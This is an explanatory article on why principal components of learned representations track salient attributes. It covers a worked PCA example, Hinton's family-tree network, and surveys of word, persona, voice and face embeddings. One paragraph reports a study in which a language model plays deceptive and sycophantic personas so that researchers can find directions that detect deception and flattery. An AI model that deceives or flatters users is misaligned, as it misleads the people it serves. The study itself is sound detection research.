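# Why the leading principal components of learned representations often track gender, generation and other salient attributes

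## What a principal component of a representation is

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Researchers often apply it to a neural network's representations, the vectors it holds for the words, people or situations it processes. The first few directions, called the leading components, often match a broad, easily named attribute, such as gender, generation in a family tree or, in a chatbot, the difference between the default assistant and the characters it can play. PCA receives no information about these attributes. Explaining the match takes some linear algebra, most of which fits into an example with four words.

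### Embeddings and hidden states

A vector is a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces word vectors by counting how often words appear near each other. In Wikipedia text, "cherry" appears near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice, while "digital" appears near "pie" 5 times and near "computer" 1,670 times. Counting this way across the whole vocabulary gives each word a long row of numbers, and words that appear near the same words get similar rows. An embedding is usually a shorter vector, perhaps a few hundred numbers, that a program learns from text so that similar words are again close together. Its individual coordinates are no longer counts of anything in particular.

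A word's stored embedding is the same wherever the word appears, so it cannot reflect context. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" means the chicken. If the last word is changed to "wide", "it" means the road, but its stored embedding stays the same. A language model, which is a network that predicts the next word from the words before it, therefore uses stored embeddings only as a starting point. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token's vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds information drawn partly from the other tokens. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. Both embeddings and hidden states count as representations.

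PCA needs one vector per item, but a model produces a hidden state for every token at every layer, so researchers must choose which hidden states to use and how to combine them. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed one vector for each of 275 roles that a chatbot can play, such as editor, jester or ghost. They gave the model five different instructions to adopt each role and asked it 240 questions under each instruction. They then discarded the answers in which it did not take on the role and averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the remaining answers, mostly at the middle layer.

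### The calculation

Suppose a very small network gives four kinship words two coordinates each (the numbers are invented): father (8, 5), son (6, 7), mother (4, 1) and daughter (2, 3).

PCA first subtracts the mean, μ, from each of the n vectors. Here μ is (5, 4), and the centred vectors are (3, 1), (1, 3), (−1, −3) and (−3, −1). Subtracting the mean removes whatever all four words have in common.

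Next comes the covariance matrix, a table of how the coordinates vary and how they vary together:

C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The average squared value of each centred coordinate is 5, and the average product of the two is 3, so C has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5). Many statisticians divide by n − 1 instead of n, which rescales every entry equally and doesn't change the principal directions or the relative variances along them.

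Now take any direction u of length one and project the centred vectors onto it. The variance of the projections is uᵀCu. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive what happens when one looks for the u that makes this quantity largest: the answer must satisfy

Cu = λu

An eigenvector of C is a vector that C stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the stretching factor. The eigenvalue equals the variance of the data along that direction. In the example, C maps (1, 1) to (8, 8) and (1, −1) to (2, −2). The first principal component is therefore the direction (1, 1), scaled to length one, with variance 8, and the second is (1, −1), scaled the same way, with variance 2. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of the eigenvalues gives each component's explained variance, 80% for the first and 20% for the second.

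Each word's score on a component is its projection, s = u · (x − μ):

| Word | Centred vector | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| father | (3, 1) | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| son | (1, 3) | 2.83 | −1.41 |
| mother | (−1, −3) | −2.83 | 1.41 |
| daughter | (−3, −1) | −2.83 | −1.41 |

Each of the network's own two coordinates mixes gender and generation. Principal component analysis in effect rotates the axes so that the first component separates the words by gender and the second by generation.

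Jolliffe and Cadima reserve "principal component" for the scores and find it confusing when others use it for the eigenvector. Work on neural networks mostly uses the term for the eigenvector, or direction, as does *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014).

### What the arithmetic fixes and what it leaves to people

If u satisfies the equation above, so does −u, so the sign of a component is arbitrary. Different software could correctly put father and son at −2.83. The grouping of words at each end is meaningful, and it stays the same under either sign.

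The components also have to be orthogonal, that is, at right angles to one another. This is a property of the method, and networks need not arrange attributes so neatly. In the example the gender and generation directions happened to be perpendicular. Suppose that parent and child differed only in the first coordinate, with father at (8, 6), son at (6, 6), mother at (4, 2) and daughter at (2, 2). The first component would then tilt by only about 4 degrees from the gender direction. The second, which has to stay perpendicular to the first, would point about 49 degrees away from the generation direction. Its scores would still put the parents on one side and the children on the other, so a plot would look fine, but anyone who took the component to be the network's generation direction would be badly off. (Nearly equal eigenvalues cause a separate difficulty, because then the data hardly determine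 the directions at all.)

The number of components is also limited, because n vectors, once centred, can vary along at most n − 1 directions, however many coordinates each has. Lu and colleagues had between 377 and 463 role vectors per model, since some roles yielded two, one for full and one for partial role-play. Each vector has thousands of coordinates. Jolliffe and Cadima caution that with so few items relative to dimensions, the components of a sample can, in some circumstances, bear little resemblance to those of the population it was drawn from.

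PCA used no labels at any step. The table would have been the same if "father" and "mother" had been called items 1 and 3. A person interprets the components afterward, as also happens outside neural networks. Jolliffe and Cadima, for example, ran PCA on nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component explained 78.8% of the variance and weighted all nine measurements with the same sign, so they interpreted it as overall size. The second explained 16.7% and gave the three length measurements the opposite sign from the six height and width measurements, so they interpreted it as an aspect of shape.

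That kind of reading is fairly safe for teeth, because their measurements already have names. The coordinates of a hidden state have no names, so researchers look at the items instead. They can list the items at the two extremes of a component or correlate the items' scores with labels they already have. Lu and colleagues examined the extremes by hand. They found roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan at one end of their first component, and evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other, which suggested that the component measures how similar a role is to the default assistant. The later components were harder to interpret, and in their table every name proposed for the third component has a question mark.

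### The set of vectors decides the question

PCA describes variation within the set it is given, so a different set can change the components and their order. Without mother and daughter, the example's mean is (7, 6), the centred vectors for father and son are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and generation explains 100% of the variance. Gender no longer varies within the set, so it affects only the mean, even though the network has not changed.

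With a broad sample, such as hidden states from thousands of ordinary conversations, PCA finds what varies most in general use. Topic, grammar and style can all be among the leading components. With a sample restricted to one category, such as words for people or roles, PCA finds how members of that category differ from each other, because centring removes what they all share. Lu and colleagues found that 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variance among their role vectors. But across 18,777 responses from a dataset of ordinary chats, the components of the role space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance. They suggest that much of the rest concerns the content and syntax of the responses. An axis can therefore explain the most variance among roles but only a modest share of the variance in ordinary conversation.

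Researchers can also apply PCA to the differences between matched pairs, items that are alike except in one attribute, to test whether changing that attribute moves the representation in a consistent direction. Father minus mother is (4, 4), and so is son minus daughter, because generation cancels in both. Ordinary centring would subtract the mean difference, (4, 4), and leave only zeros. Researchers can instead skip the centring, a variant that Jolliffe and Cadima describe, or centre each pair on its own midpoint. The second method turns the four words into (2, 2), (−2, −2), (2, 2) and (−2, −2), which puts all the variance on gender. The first component will then naturally track gender, because the pairing removed the main other source of variance. The share of the variance along a single direction is more informative, and in a real network with many pairs it will be less than 100%.

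### Two methods that use labels

A researcher who already knows which attribute to look for can find a direction for it more directly. The mean-difference direction is the average representation of one labelled group minus that of the other. In the example, the male words average (7, 6) and the female words (3, 2), so the direction is (4, 4), the same as the first component apart from its length. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the representations. It is usually linear, which means that it computes w · x + b and converts the result into a probability that the item has the attribute. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and the vector w is then the probe's direction. Both methods can find a direction for an attribute that accounts for little variance, provided that the difference between the groups is consistent.

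*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how much labels help in finding a concept's direction. For each of 500 concepts, the study took 144 training texts, half of which expressed the concept, and derived directions from the hidden states of two language models. It then scored new texts by projecting them onto each direction, and measured the chance that a text with the concept scored higher than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Mean-difference directions averaged 0.942 and probes 0.940, against 0.652 for the first principal component. A variant that runs PCA on differences between randomly paired representations reached 0.712; random pairs, unlike matched ones, hold nothing constant. The plain component was computed only from texts that contained the concept, and centring removes what such texts share. This probably doesn't explain its low score, because using all the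 texts made no significant difference. It seems more likely that the concept was not the main way in which the texts differed.

PCA did much better in Mahadik and Skapars (2026), *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*. The researchers had a small language model play eight deceptive personas (such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator), seven honest ones (such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker) and its default self, and averaged the hidden states into one vector per persona. The first component cleanly separated the deceptive personas from the honest ones. The researchers also built a second set of personas around sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user. When they used the resulting directions to score ten datasets not used to find them, the first component and the mean-difference direction performed most consistently. Computing the first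 component required no labels, but the researchers had picked nearly every persona because it was clearly on one side or the other, so much of the labelling was done before PCA began.

The first principal component and the mean difference can also point in moderately different directions. Lu and colleagues subtracted the average vector of the fully played roles from the default assistant's vector and compared the result with their first component. At the middle layer of all three models, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was above 0.71. That is close for a space with thousands of dimensions, but it still allows an angle of almost 45 degrees. They recommend the mean difference for work on other models, because the first component is not guaranteed to be an assistant axis in those models.

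### Two senses of "salient"

Gender and generation are salient to people, who notice them quickly and have words for them. Researchers also call an attribute salient when it accounts for a large share of the variance in a set of representations. Lu and colleagues use the word in roughly this second sense when they write that the "Assistant-ness" of a persona is salient to the model. Their evidence is that when they repeated the analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles, the first component again ran from assistant-like traits (conscientious, methodical, calm) to discouraged ones (flippant, mercurial, bitter).

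An attribute can matter to people without accounting for much of the variance in a set of vectors, and the leading component can track a difference that nobody has a word for. The frequent overlap between the two therefore needs an explanation. The variance along an axis also doesn't show whether the network uses that axis to produce its output. Researchers test this by intervening on hidden states, for instance by adding a vector along the axis (steering) or removing the part that lies along it (ablation). Even if an axis separates men from women, or assistants from ghosts, "gender" or "assistant" may not be the right name for it.

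## The 1986 family tree network, which learned generation but not sex

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a small network on facts about who is related to whom. The network developed units for nationality and generation, neither of which appeared in its input. It developed none for a person's sex, even though every relation word (husband, aunt, nephew) refers to one sex only.

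### The facts and the network

The facts came from two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. In the English tree, Christopher and Penelope are the parents of Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine are the parents of James and Jennifer. Victoria and James are married and have two children, Colin and Charlotte. Arthur is married to Margaret, and Jennifer is married to Charles. Each person in the English tree has an Italian counterpart in the same position.

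The relation words were father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. The network received a person and a relation, such as Colin and "aunt", and had to produce everyone who fits, here Jennifer and Margaret. The two trees yield 104 such questions. (Later papers count 112 facts, because each of the four grandchildren has two aunts and two uncles.)

The input layer had 24 units for people and 12 for relations. To ask about Colin's aunts, Hinton switched on the "Colin" unit and the "aunt" unit and left the rest off. This coding makes every person equally different from every other. PCA on the 24 person inputs would give 23 components with equal variance, about 4.3% each, so there would be no leading component. Hinton chose this coding to make the problem hard, noting that in many other tasks an attribute such as being male correlates with visible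 properties such as size.

The person units fed a group of 6 units, and the relation units fed another 6. Both groups fed a central layer of 12, followed by a layer of 6 and then 24 output units, one per possible answer. Because only one person unit was on at a time, the weights from that unit to the first group of 6 determined the person's representation.

Training consisted of 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 questions. After each sweep, back-propagation calculated how the squared error of the outputs would change with each weight, and adjusted the weights to reduce it. Hinton then shrank every weight by 0.2%, a step called weight decay. Over the full training run, decay alone would cut a weight to about 5% of its starting size, but if a weight helps the network answer, the error-reducing adjustments counteract the decay. The final size of a weight therefore indicates how useful it is,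 so the absence of an attribute is informative too.

### What the person units encoded

Hinton examined the 24 weights into each of the six person units. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar representations. The network could reuse much of what it learned about one family for the other.

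These attributes are useful because they let one rule cover many facts. *Learning to predict the next word*, a later set of lecture slides by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, gives the example that if the person is in generation 3 and the relation goes up one generation, the answer is in generation 2. This rule covers the fathers, mothers, uncles and aunts of all four grandchildren. The rule for nationality is even simpler. No relation crosses between the families, so the answer always has the same nationality as the person in the question.

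If the network had learned such rules, it should also have correctly answered questions left out of training. Hinton trained it twice from different random weights and tested it each time on the four remaining questions. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. This is far better than guessing among 24 people, but eight answers are a very small sample. In *Analogical Inferences in the Family Trees Task*, Varona-Moya and Cobos (2012) argued that the test items were unsuitable and that the experiment lacked a control condition to show that the network was reasoning by analogy from one family to the other. Their own experiment, designed to fix both problems, supported Hinton's conclusion. According to *Kinship* (Hinton, 1986), the public version of the dataset, FOIL, a rule-learning program rather than a neural network, later got 78 of 80 test cases right.

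### Why none of them encoded sex

Hinton called the lack of a sex unit "initially surprising" and thought the choice of relation words probably explained it. Each of the 12 words determines the sex of the answer. A wife is female and an uncle is male, whoever the question is about, so the sex of the first person adds no information about the sex of the answer.

Christopher and Penelope, for example, are both English, in the oldest generation and in the same branch. If the network gave them identical representations, the relation word, "wife" or "husband", would still determine whether the answer is the woman or the man in that position. The couple also have the same son and daughter, so no question in the set requires the network to tell them apart as inputs.

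The network did represent sex elsewhere, and only its representation of the first person could omit it. One of the six relation units was devoted entirely to predicting the sex of the answer. The six units just before the output must also have carried that information in some form, because Christopher and Penelope have separate output units.

Hinton predicted that the network would have learned to encode sex if the relations had included one such as "spouse", but he did not test this. "Spouse" does not specify the sex of the answer, so if Christopher and Penelope had identical representations, the network would give the same answer for both, and at least one would be wrong. Encoding the first person's sex would solve the problem, because spouses in these trees are always of opposite sexes. This explanation is easy to miss because *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart,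 Hinton and Williams, 1986), the better-known account of the network, describes the units for nationality, generation and branch but does not mention sex.

An attribute that is obvious to people may not be useful to a network. Sex is at least as obvious as branch of the family to a person reading the trees, but branch helped the network predict the answer and the first person's sex did not. An attribute is worth representing when it improves the output and the rest of the input does not already supply it. Hinton examined single units, not principal components, so his result does not rank the attributes by variance. He could also have overlooked a weak trace of sex spread across several units.

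### The same families in Linear Relational Embedding

Hinton later returned to the problem with Alberto Paccanaro and a different kind of model. In Linear Relational Embedding, each person is a vector and each relation is a matrix. Multiplying the person's vector a by the matrix R should give a result close to the vector b of the right answer:

Ra ≈ b

Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, could not train the model just by minimising the distance between Ra and b, because it could reach a distance of zero by setting everything to zero. They instead maximised

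G = Σ (1/K) log [ exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) / Σᵥ exp(−‖Ra − v‖²) ]

The outer sum runs over the facts, v runs over the vectors of all 24 people, and K is the number of right answers to the question. The fraction approaches one only if Ra is much closer to the right person's vector than to anyone else's. Each person has one vector, used both in questions and as an answer, whereas the 1986 network had separate units for the two roles.

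One of their experiments came close to testing the "spouse" prediction. They replaced the 12 relation words with six that do not specify sex: spouse, child, parent, sibling, and the Italian words *nipote* (nephew or niece) and *zii* (uncle or aunt). With two numbers per person, the model used one for nationality and the other for generation. Christopher and Penelope received identical vectors, as did Andrew and Christine, and Colin and Charlotte, so the model treated Christopher as his own spouse as well as Penelope's. This and the crowding of other relatives' vectors caused 14 errors on the 112 facts. With three numbers per person, the model made no errors.

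A perfect score thus required a third dimension, and the model had confused only male–female pairs. This fits the prediction, but it is not a clean test, because Paccanaro and Hinton did not identify the third dimension as sex and had changed both the model and the whole set of relations.

The two-number solution also shows that a model can represent generation without using the same direction for everyone. The two families were mirror images through the origin, so each Italian's vector was the negative of the English counterpart's. One matrix can therefore serve both families, because a matrix R that takes a to b also takes −a to −b. But generation then runs in opposite directions in the two families. English grandparents had negative values on the generation coordinate and English grandchildren had large positive ones, while the Italian values were reversed. Averaged across both families,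 grandparents and grandchildren would both be at zero, so a mean-difference direction for generation would vanish, even though generation is clear within each family.

Paccanaro and Hinton (2001), in *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, returned to the original 12 relation words and represented each person with three numbers. A plane could separate the English from the Italians, and the sign of the third number almost perfectly indicated nationality. The families were again mirror images. The model also generalised better than the 1986 network. After the researchers added a way to output "don't know", it was correct for all 288 combinations of a person and a relation, including those with no answer, such as Christopher's father.

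Generation also appeared when Paccanaro and Hinton trained the model on 644 facts about a real family, 49 relatives of one of the two researchers. One coordinate was negative for the first, third and fifth generations and positive for the second and fourth, and its magnitude shrank within each of these series. Multiplying the coordinate by a number slightly above −1 at each step down the tree would produce this pattern. A person's position on such an axis reveals their generation, but the generations are not in order along it.

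### Principal components of the learned vectors

A 2026 replication, cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, applied PCA to the six-unit person representations. The first component separated the English from the Italians, and the second separated the generations. Three of the six units distinguished nationality, and PCA combined their shared variation into one axis.

The replication is suggestive at best. Its plots come from one training run, and only 6 of 10 runs learned all the training facts. cybertronai also changed the type of unit, the error measure and some of the family links. The first two components explained about 64% of the variance, but with only six units they had to explain at least a third. The analysis covered nationality, generation and branch, but not sex.

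Sex can appear on a leading component in a different layer. *family_trees* (2023), a teaching simulation of Hinton's task, applies PCA to the central layer, which combines information about the person and the relation. When the points are labelled by relation, one axis can show relative age and the other can separate male relations from female ones, although the exact pattern depends on the starting weights. This is consistent with Hinton's explanation, since the relation word brings the answer's sex into that layer. Some of the structure is present even before training, when the weights are random, because questions with the same relation word share part of their input.

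Changing the task can put sex into the person vectors as well. In *Generalization from Starvation*, Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) trained small networks to take two members of a real family and output which of 18 relations held between them. A network needs information about a person's sex to choose between "father" and "mother", or "husband" and "wife", and here no relation word in the input supplies it. The researchers tried 200 random starts for each of three families and analysed the runs that reached perfect training accuracy: 52 for the Kennedys, 85 for the Rothschilds and 194 for the Nehru-Gandhis. In PCA plots, most of the resulting person vectors showed both generation and gender. When they trained networks on the same Kennedy tree with only the relation "descendant of", for which sex is irrelevant, the vectors formed a two-dimensional layout in which each person's descendants lie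 within a cone starting at that person.

Even when a task depends on an attribute, training may not place it neatly on the leading components. In *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained several networks on a 127-person tree with three relations that ignore sex: parent, grandparent and sibling. They compared the usual training objective, cross-entropy, with one based on distance. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding higher scores for the right answer without limit, whereas the distance-based objective reaches its minimum once the network's internal vector coincides with the answer's vector. Of the four types of network, only a simple layered one with the distance-based objective produced vectors whose first two components recovered the tree. The same kind of network trained with cross-entropy did not.

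## Where salient attributes have been found on the leading components

In *The Echoes of the 'I'*, Smirnov (2024) studied how 913,230 users of VK, a Russian social network, wrote about themselves in 62.7 million posts. The first principal component matched gender almost perfectly, and the next two followed age.

### One word, split by its author

Every VK profile includes a gender and an age. Smirnov replaced each singular first-person pronoun with a token that recorded both, so that "I" from a woman of 20 and "I" from a man of 45 became two different words. The 100-dimensional embeddings came from a method that learns word vectors by predicting each word from its neighbours. Two "I" tokens therefore end up close together if their groups use "I" among similar words.

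Across the tokens, the first component had a correlation of 0.986 with gender. (A correlation of 1 would mean that all the women's tokens had one score and all the men's another.) The second component followed age among authors younger than about 25 or 26, with a rank correlation of 0.965, and the third followed age among older authors, at 0.928. Smirnov suggests that the switch reflects the move from university to work, though PCA can also spread a single, smoothly varying attribute over two components.

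Russian grammar alone could have produced the gender result. Nouns and adjectives have masculine and feminine forms, so a man who is ready writes *gotov* and a woman writes *gotova*. If left in the text, these endings would pull the women's tokens toward feminine forms and the men's toward masculine ones, whatever the topic. Smirnov therefore converted all nouns and adjectives to a standard form before training. But Russian past-tense verbs also show gender ("I said" is *ya skazal* for a man and *ya skazala* for a woman), and Smirnov doesn't mention converting verbs. If the verb endings stayed in the text, they often stood right beside the pronoun, and some of the 0.986 may reflect grammar.

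There is some evidence that content differed too. Smirnov built a separate axis from adjectives that people in surveys associate with women (such as "affectionate") or with men (such as "courageous"). The women's and men's tokens fell on the corresponding sides of this axis, and the gap between them narrowed with age. The link between gender and the first component also held when the training method, the number of dimensions and the amount of text were changed, but all of those runs used the same corpus, so any grammatical artefact would affect them all.

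Smirnov does not give the component's share of the variance. Few other attributes could have appeared on the first component, also because all the tokens stand for the same word and differ only in the author's gender and age, and whatever correlates with them. The more informative finding is that gender appeared on an earlier component than age.

### Pairs of gendered words

The matched-pair version of PCA narrows the set further, to words that come in male and female versions. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied it to 300-dimensional word embeddings trained on Google News to find one direction for gender, which they could use to measure and reduce stereotypes in the embeddings. A single pair such as "man" and "woman" is unreliable because "man" is also an exclamation and a verb, so they combined ten pairs, including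 she/he, mother/father and herself/himself.

PCA on these pairs measures how nearly parallel their differences are. Call the difference vectors d₁, d₂ and so on. With each pair centred on its own midpoint, the first component is the direction u for which this share is largest:

share = Σ (u · dᵢ)² / Σ ‖dᵢ‖²

The first component explains 100% of the variance if all the differences are parallel, but only 10% if there are ten differences of equal length, all perpendicular to one another. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the first component explained most of the variance, far more than any other. When they repeatedly drew ten random vectors for comparison, the explained variance declined gradually from one component to the next.

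In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) applied the method to four language models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. For each gendered word, they took 3,000 Wikipedia sentences and copied each one with the word swapped for its counterpart. "She" and "he" therefore appeared in the same 6,000 contexts, and averaging each word's hidden states over them cancelled out differences in topic. They used nine of the ten original pairs, leaving out Mary/John because they planned to test the direction on first names.

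The first component of the differences between the words in nine gender pairs explained 32% to 42% of the variance, depending on the model. For ten pairs of random words in one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, the variance was spread much more evenly across components. Nine unrelated differences of equal length would give a first component of about 11%, so the gender pairs clearly share a direction, but it is far from the whole difference between the words. If the nine differences all had the same length and the same angle to one another, a share of 32% to 42% would mean an angle of about 70 to 76 degrees.

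To check that the component captured gender beyond those 18 words, An and colleagues placed 470 American first names in a fixed set of Wikipedia sentences and trained classifiers to predict whether a name belongs mostly to women or mostly to men. One classifier used the name's full hidden state, which has thousands of coordinates, while the others used a single number, the projection onto one direction. The accuracies below are percentages for logistic regression, averaged over five splits of the names.

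| Model | Full hidden state | First component | Second component | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5 | 75.2 | 50.8 | 47.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0 | 67.8 | 58.4 | 55.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6 | 80.6 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7 | 70.6 | 49.1 | 55.6 |

In three of the models, the first component alone did about as well as the full hidden state or better. It did better in two of them, probably because a classifier with thousands of inputs and only about 330 training names overfits. Mistral was the exception, and its gap in explained variance between the first and second components was also smaller.

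The link to the models' behaviour was less reliable. An and colleagues asked each model to name a person's occupation from a biography. They used 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations and inserted each of the 470 names in turn. Llama recognised dietitians more often when they had feminine names and pastors more often when they had masculine ones. For every occupation, the researchers computed how strongly accuracy rose or fell with the femininity of the name, and how strongly the probability of the right answer rose or fell with the name's position on the gender direction. Across occupations, the two measures were moderately correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. The second measure failed to show biased predictions for some occupations, including nurse and journalist, and wrongly indicated bias for others, including physician and accountant. The researchers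 did not test whether changing the hidden states along the gender direction would change the predictions.

Neither pair study can show that gender dominates a network's representations as a whole, because the pairing selects for gender. Pairs such as walk/walked would presumably put tense on the first component of the same network. Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured 327 occupation words and found an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.08 with the gender direction. A word with exactly that cosine has 0.6% of its squared length along the direction.

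Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, sorted the first names in three sets of word embeddings into 12 clusters, without giving the algorithm any information about the people who have those names. The clusters differed in race and age as well as gender, and one consisted largely of Israeli names. Clustering doesn't rank attributes by variance, so this result doesn't show which of them would lead in a PCA of the same names.

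### Personality traits

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) studies 385 personality scales, such as cowardly–brave and warm–cold, in the language model Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The scales came from an online quiz in which people rate fictional characters. The researchers wanted only scales about character and behaviour, so before the analysis they dropped those about gender, age, nationality, physical appearance and occupation. With the gender scales removed, the leading component had to be something other than gender.

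The direction for each scale came from responses the model gave while playing characters from either end of the scale. For "cunning", for example, the model was told it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning, and was given a situation to respond to. Five characters, ten situations and three attempts gave up to 150 responses for each end. A second model screened out responses that did not clearly show the trait. The direction was then the difference between the mean hidden states for the two ends at layer 20.

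The first principal component of the 385 directions explained 37% of the variance, the second 22%, and the third less than 10%. The scales with the largest weights on the first component included knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy and deep–shallow. On the second, they included warm–cold, cruel–kind and forgiving–vengeful. These components resemble the intellectual and social dimensions that Rosenberg and colleagues found in 1968 when they asked people to judge which traits go together.

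Geng and colleagues also calculated how similar each pair of scales was in the model and in the quiz data, which contained 77 million human ratings of 2,000 characters. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.765. Some of this agreement may come from the method, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose which characters the model would play. When they named only the trait and no character, the correlation on a common set of 220 scales fell from 0.775 to 0.635, which is still substantial.

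Geng and colleagues studied only one model and did not test whether it uses either axis. Because the gender scale was removed, the result also does not show how high gender would have ranked. In a set made up entirely of personality traits, the leading components were two very broad evaluations, of competence and warmth, much as the leading component in Lu and colleagues' set of roles was distance from the default assistant.

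### Voices

Gender appears unusually often on the leading components of voice representations. A text-to-speech system that can imitate many people usually learns one embedding per speaker as it learns to reproduce that speaker's recordings. *Deep Voice 2* (2017) describes gender as the most apparent pattern on the first two components of such embeddings, with the speaker's region also visible. *Deep Voice 3* (2017) shows men and women clearly separated on the first two components, both for a set of 108 speakers and for a set of 2,484.

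Markopoulos, Maniati and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Multilingual Gender-Ambiguous Text-to-Speech Voices*, examined a system trained on 1,196 speakers of five languages, with roughly equal numbers of men and women. Information about gender was spread widely across the original 256 coordinates. PCA concentrated it mostly in the first two components, where a straight line almost separated men from women. The researchers picked points near that line to create voices that listeners would find hard to classify as male or female.

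Their listening tests also indicated that the later components hold enough information about gender to change what people hear. For each chosen point, they made two voices with the same scores on the first two components but different scores on the remaining 254. The first voice had remaining scores of zero, the average, while the second took them from a blend of the nearest male and female speakers. At one of these points, listeners heard the first voice as probably female and the second as male.

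In speaker embeddings, the leading component may track pitch more than gender itself. *Personalized Voice Synthesis through Human-in-the-Loop Coordinate Descent* (2024) reports a PCA of 2,293 speakers' embeddings from the ECAPA-TDNN network. The first 16 of 192 components explained over 75% of the variance, and the first few corresponded mainly to pitch. In embeddings from a different system, VITS, moving along most components changed both pitch and other qualities of the voice.

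Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, found pitch and gender on the same component in WavLM, a network that learns from audio without labels. WavLM produces a vector for each short slice of sound. The researchers averaged these vectors over whole utterances, which cancels much of the variation between speech sounds and leaves more of what is constant about the speaker and the recording. In layer 6, the first component was more strongly related to both average pitch and gender than any other component was. It also tracked jitter, which measures how unsteady the pitch is. The second component followed loudness and speaking rate.

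The researchers measured these relationships on only 100 utterances by five men and five women, too few speakers to separate pitch from gender. They also added multiples of the first component's direction to every slice of an utterance and turned the result back into sound. Average pitch moved between about 100 and 300 Hz, while loudness changed by only about 5 decibels. Shifting along the second component raised loudness from 40 to 70 decibels. The effect on pitch levelled off about four standard deviations from the mean. They measured acoustic properties and did not test whether listeners heard a speaker of a different gender.

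A related experiment did reverse the gender of the voice, although it used a network's weights instead of its representations. In *Eigenvoice Synthesis based on Model Editing for Speaker Generation*, Murata, Miyazaki and colleagues (2025) adapted copies of one text-to-speech model to five men and five women, then ran the equivalent of PCA on the changes in the weights. The sign of the first component matched the speaker's gender in all ten cases, and reversing the sign produced speech of the opposite gender. With only ten speakers, split evenly by gender, the set was about as favourable as possible to finding gender on the first component.

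### Faces

PCA was an early success at finding controls for image generators. StyleGAN2 is a network that converts a random vector into a list of 512 numbers and then builds a picture from them. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) ran PCA on a million of these lists, sampled from a version trained on portrait photographs. Moving along the first component changed the apparent gender of the face and little else. Moving along the second turned the head and also changed apparent gender. Applying that second change only to the network's first few layers turned the head with little other change.

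The researchers judged these effects by eye and did not measure how closely the first component tracked gender. The first 100 components explained 85% of the variance, and the remaining 412 explained only 15%. The controls also reproduced some patterns in the training photographs. At one extreme, the "male" direction tended to put the person in front of a microphone. In the same type of network trained on cats, the first eight components mostly controlled the animal's pose and the camera angle.

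The results for networks that recognise people are more mixed and better quantified. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, tested five commercial face recognition systems on 333 people. The companies do not disclose their representations, so the researchers used the similarity scores the systems assign to pairs of photographs. They averaged the scores for each pair of people and ran PCA on the resulting 333-by-333 table.

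In all five systems, the first two components grouped people by gender and race, and together they explained 12% to 27% of the variance. Across all the components, however, differences between demographic groups accounted for an average of only 10% of the variance (range 6% to 14%), and on average only 14 of the 333 components showed any significant grouping. Most of the variation in the scores was therefore between individuals in the same group. As a control, an iris recognition system was tested on the same people. Its first ten components showed no significant grouping, so the method does not find demographic groups in every system.

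Howard and colleagues then recomputed the similarity scores without the components that grouped people by gender and race. This reduced the extra similarity between strangers from the same group, but it also narrowed the gap between scores for the same person and scores for different people, so the removed components had helped somewhat with recognition.

In another face recognition network, gender was hardly a leading attribute. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020) analysed how a layer of 512 units responded to 22,357 photographs of 3,531 people. A linear classifier predicted gender from that layer with 91.1% accuracy, but gender explained only 0.45% of the variance of a typical unit, while the person's identity explained 69.1%. After PCA, information about identity was strongest on the components with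 the most variance. Information about gender peaked at roughly components 2 to 10 and again at 164 to 202.

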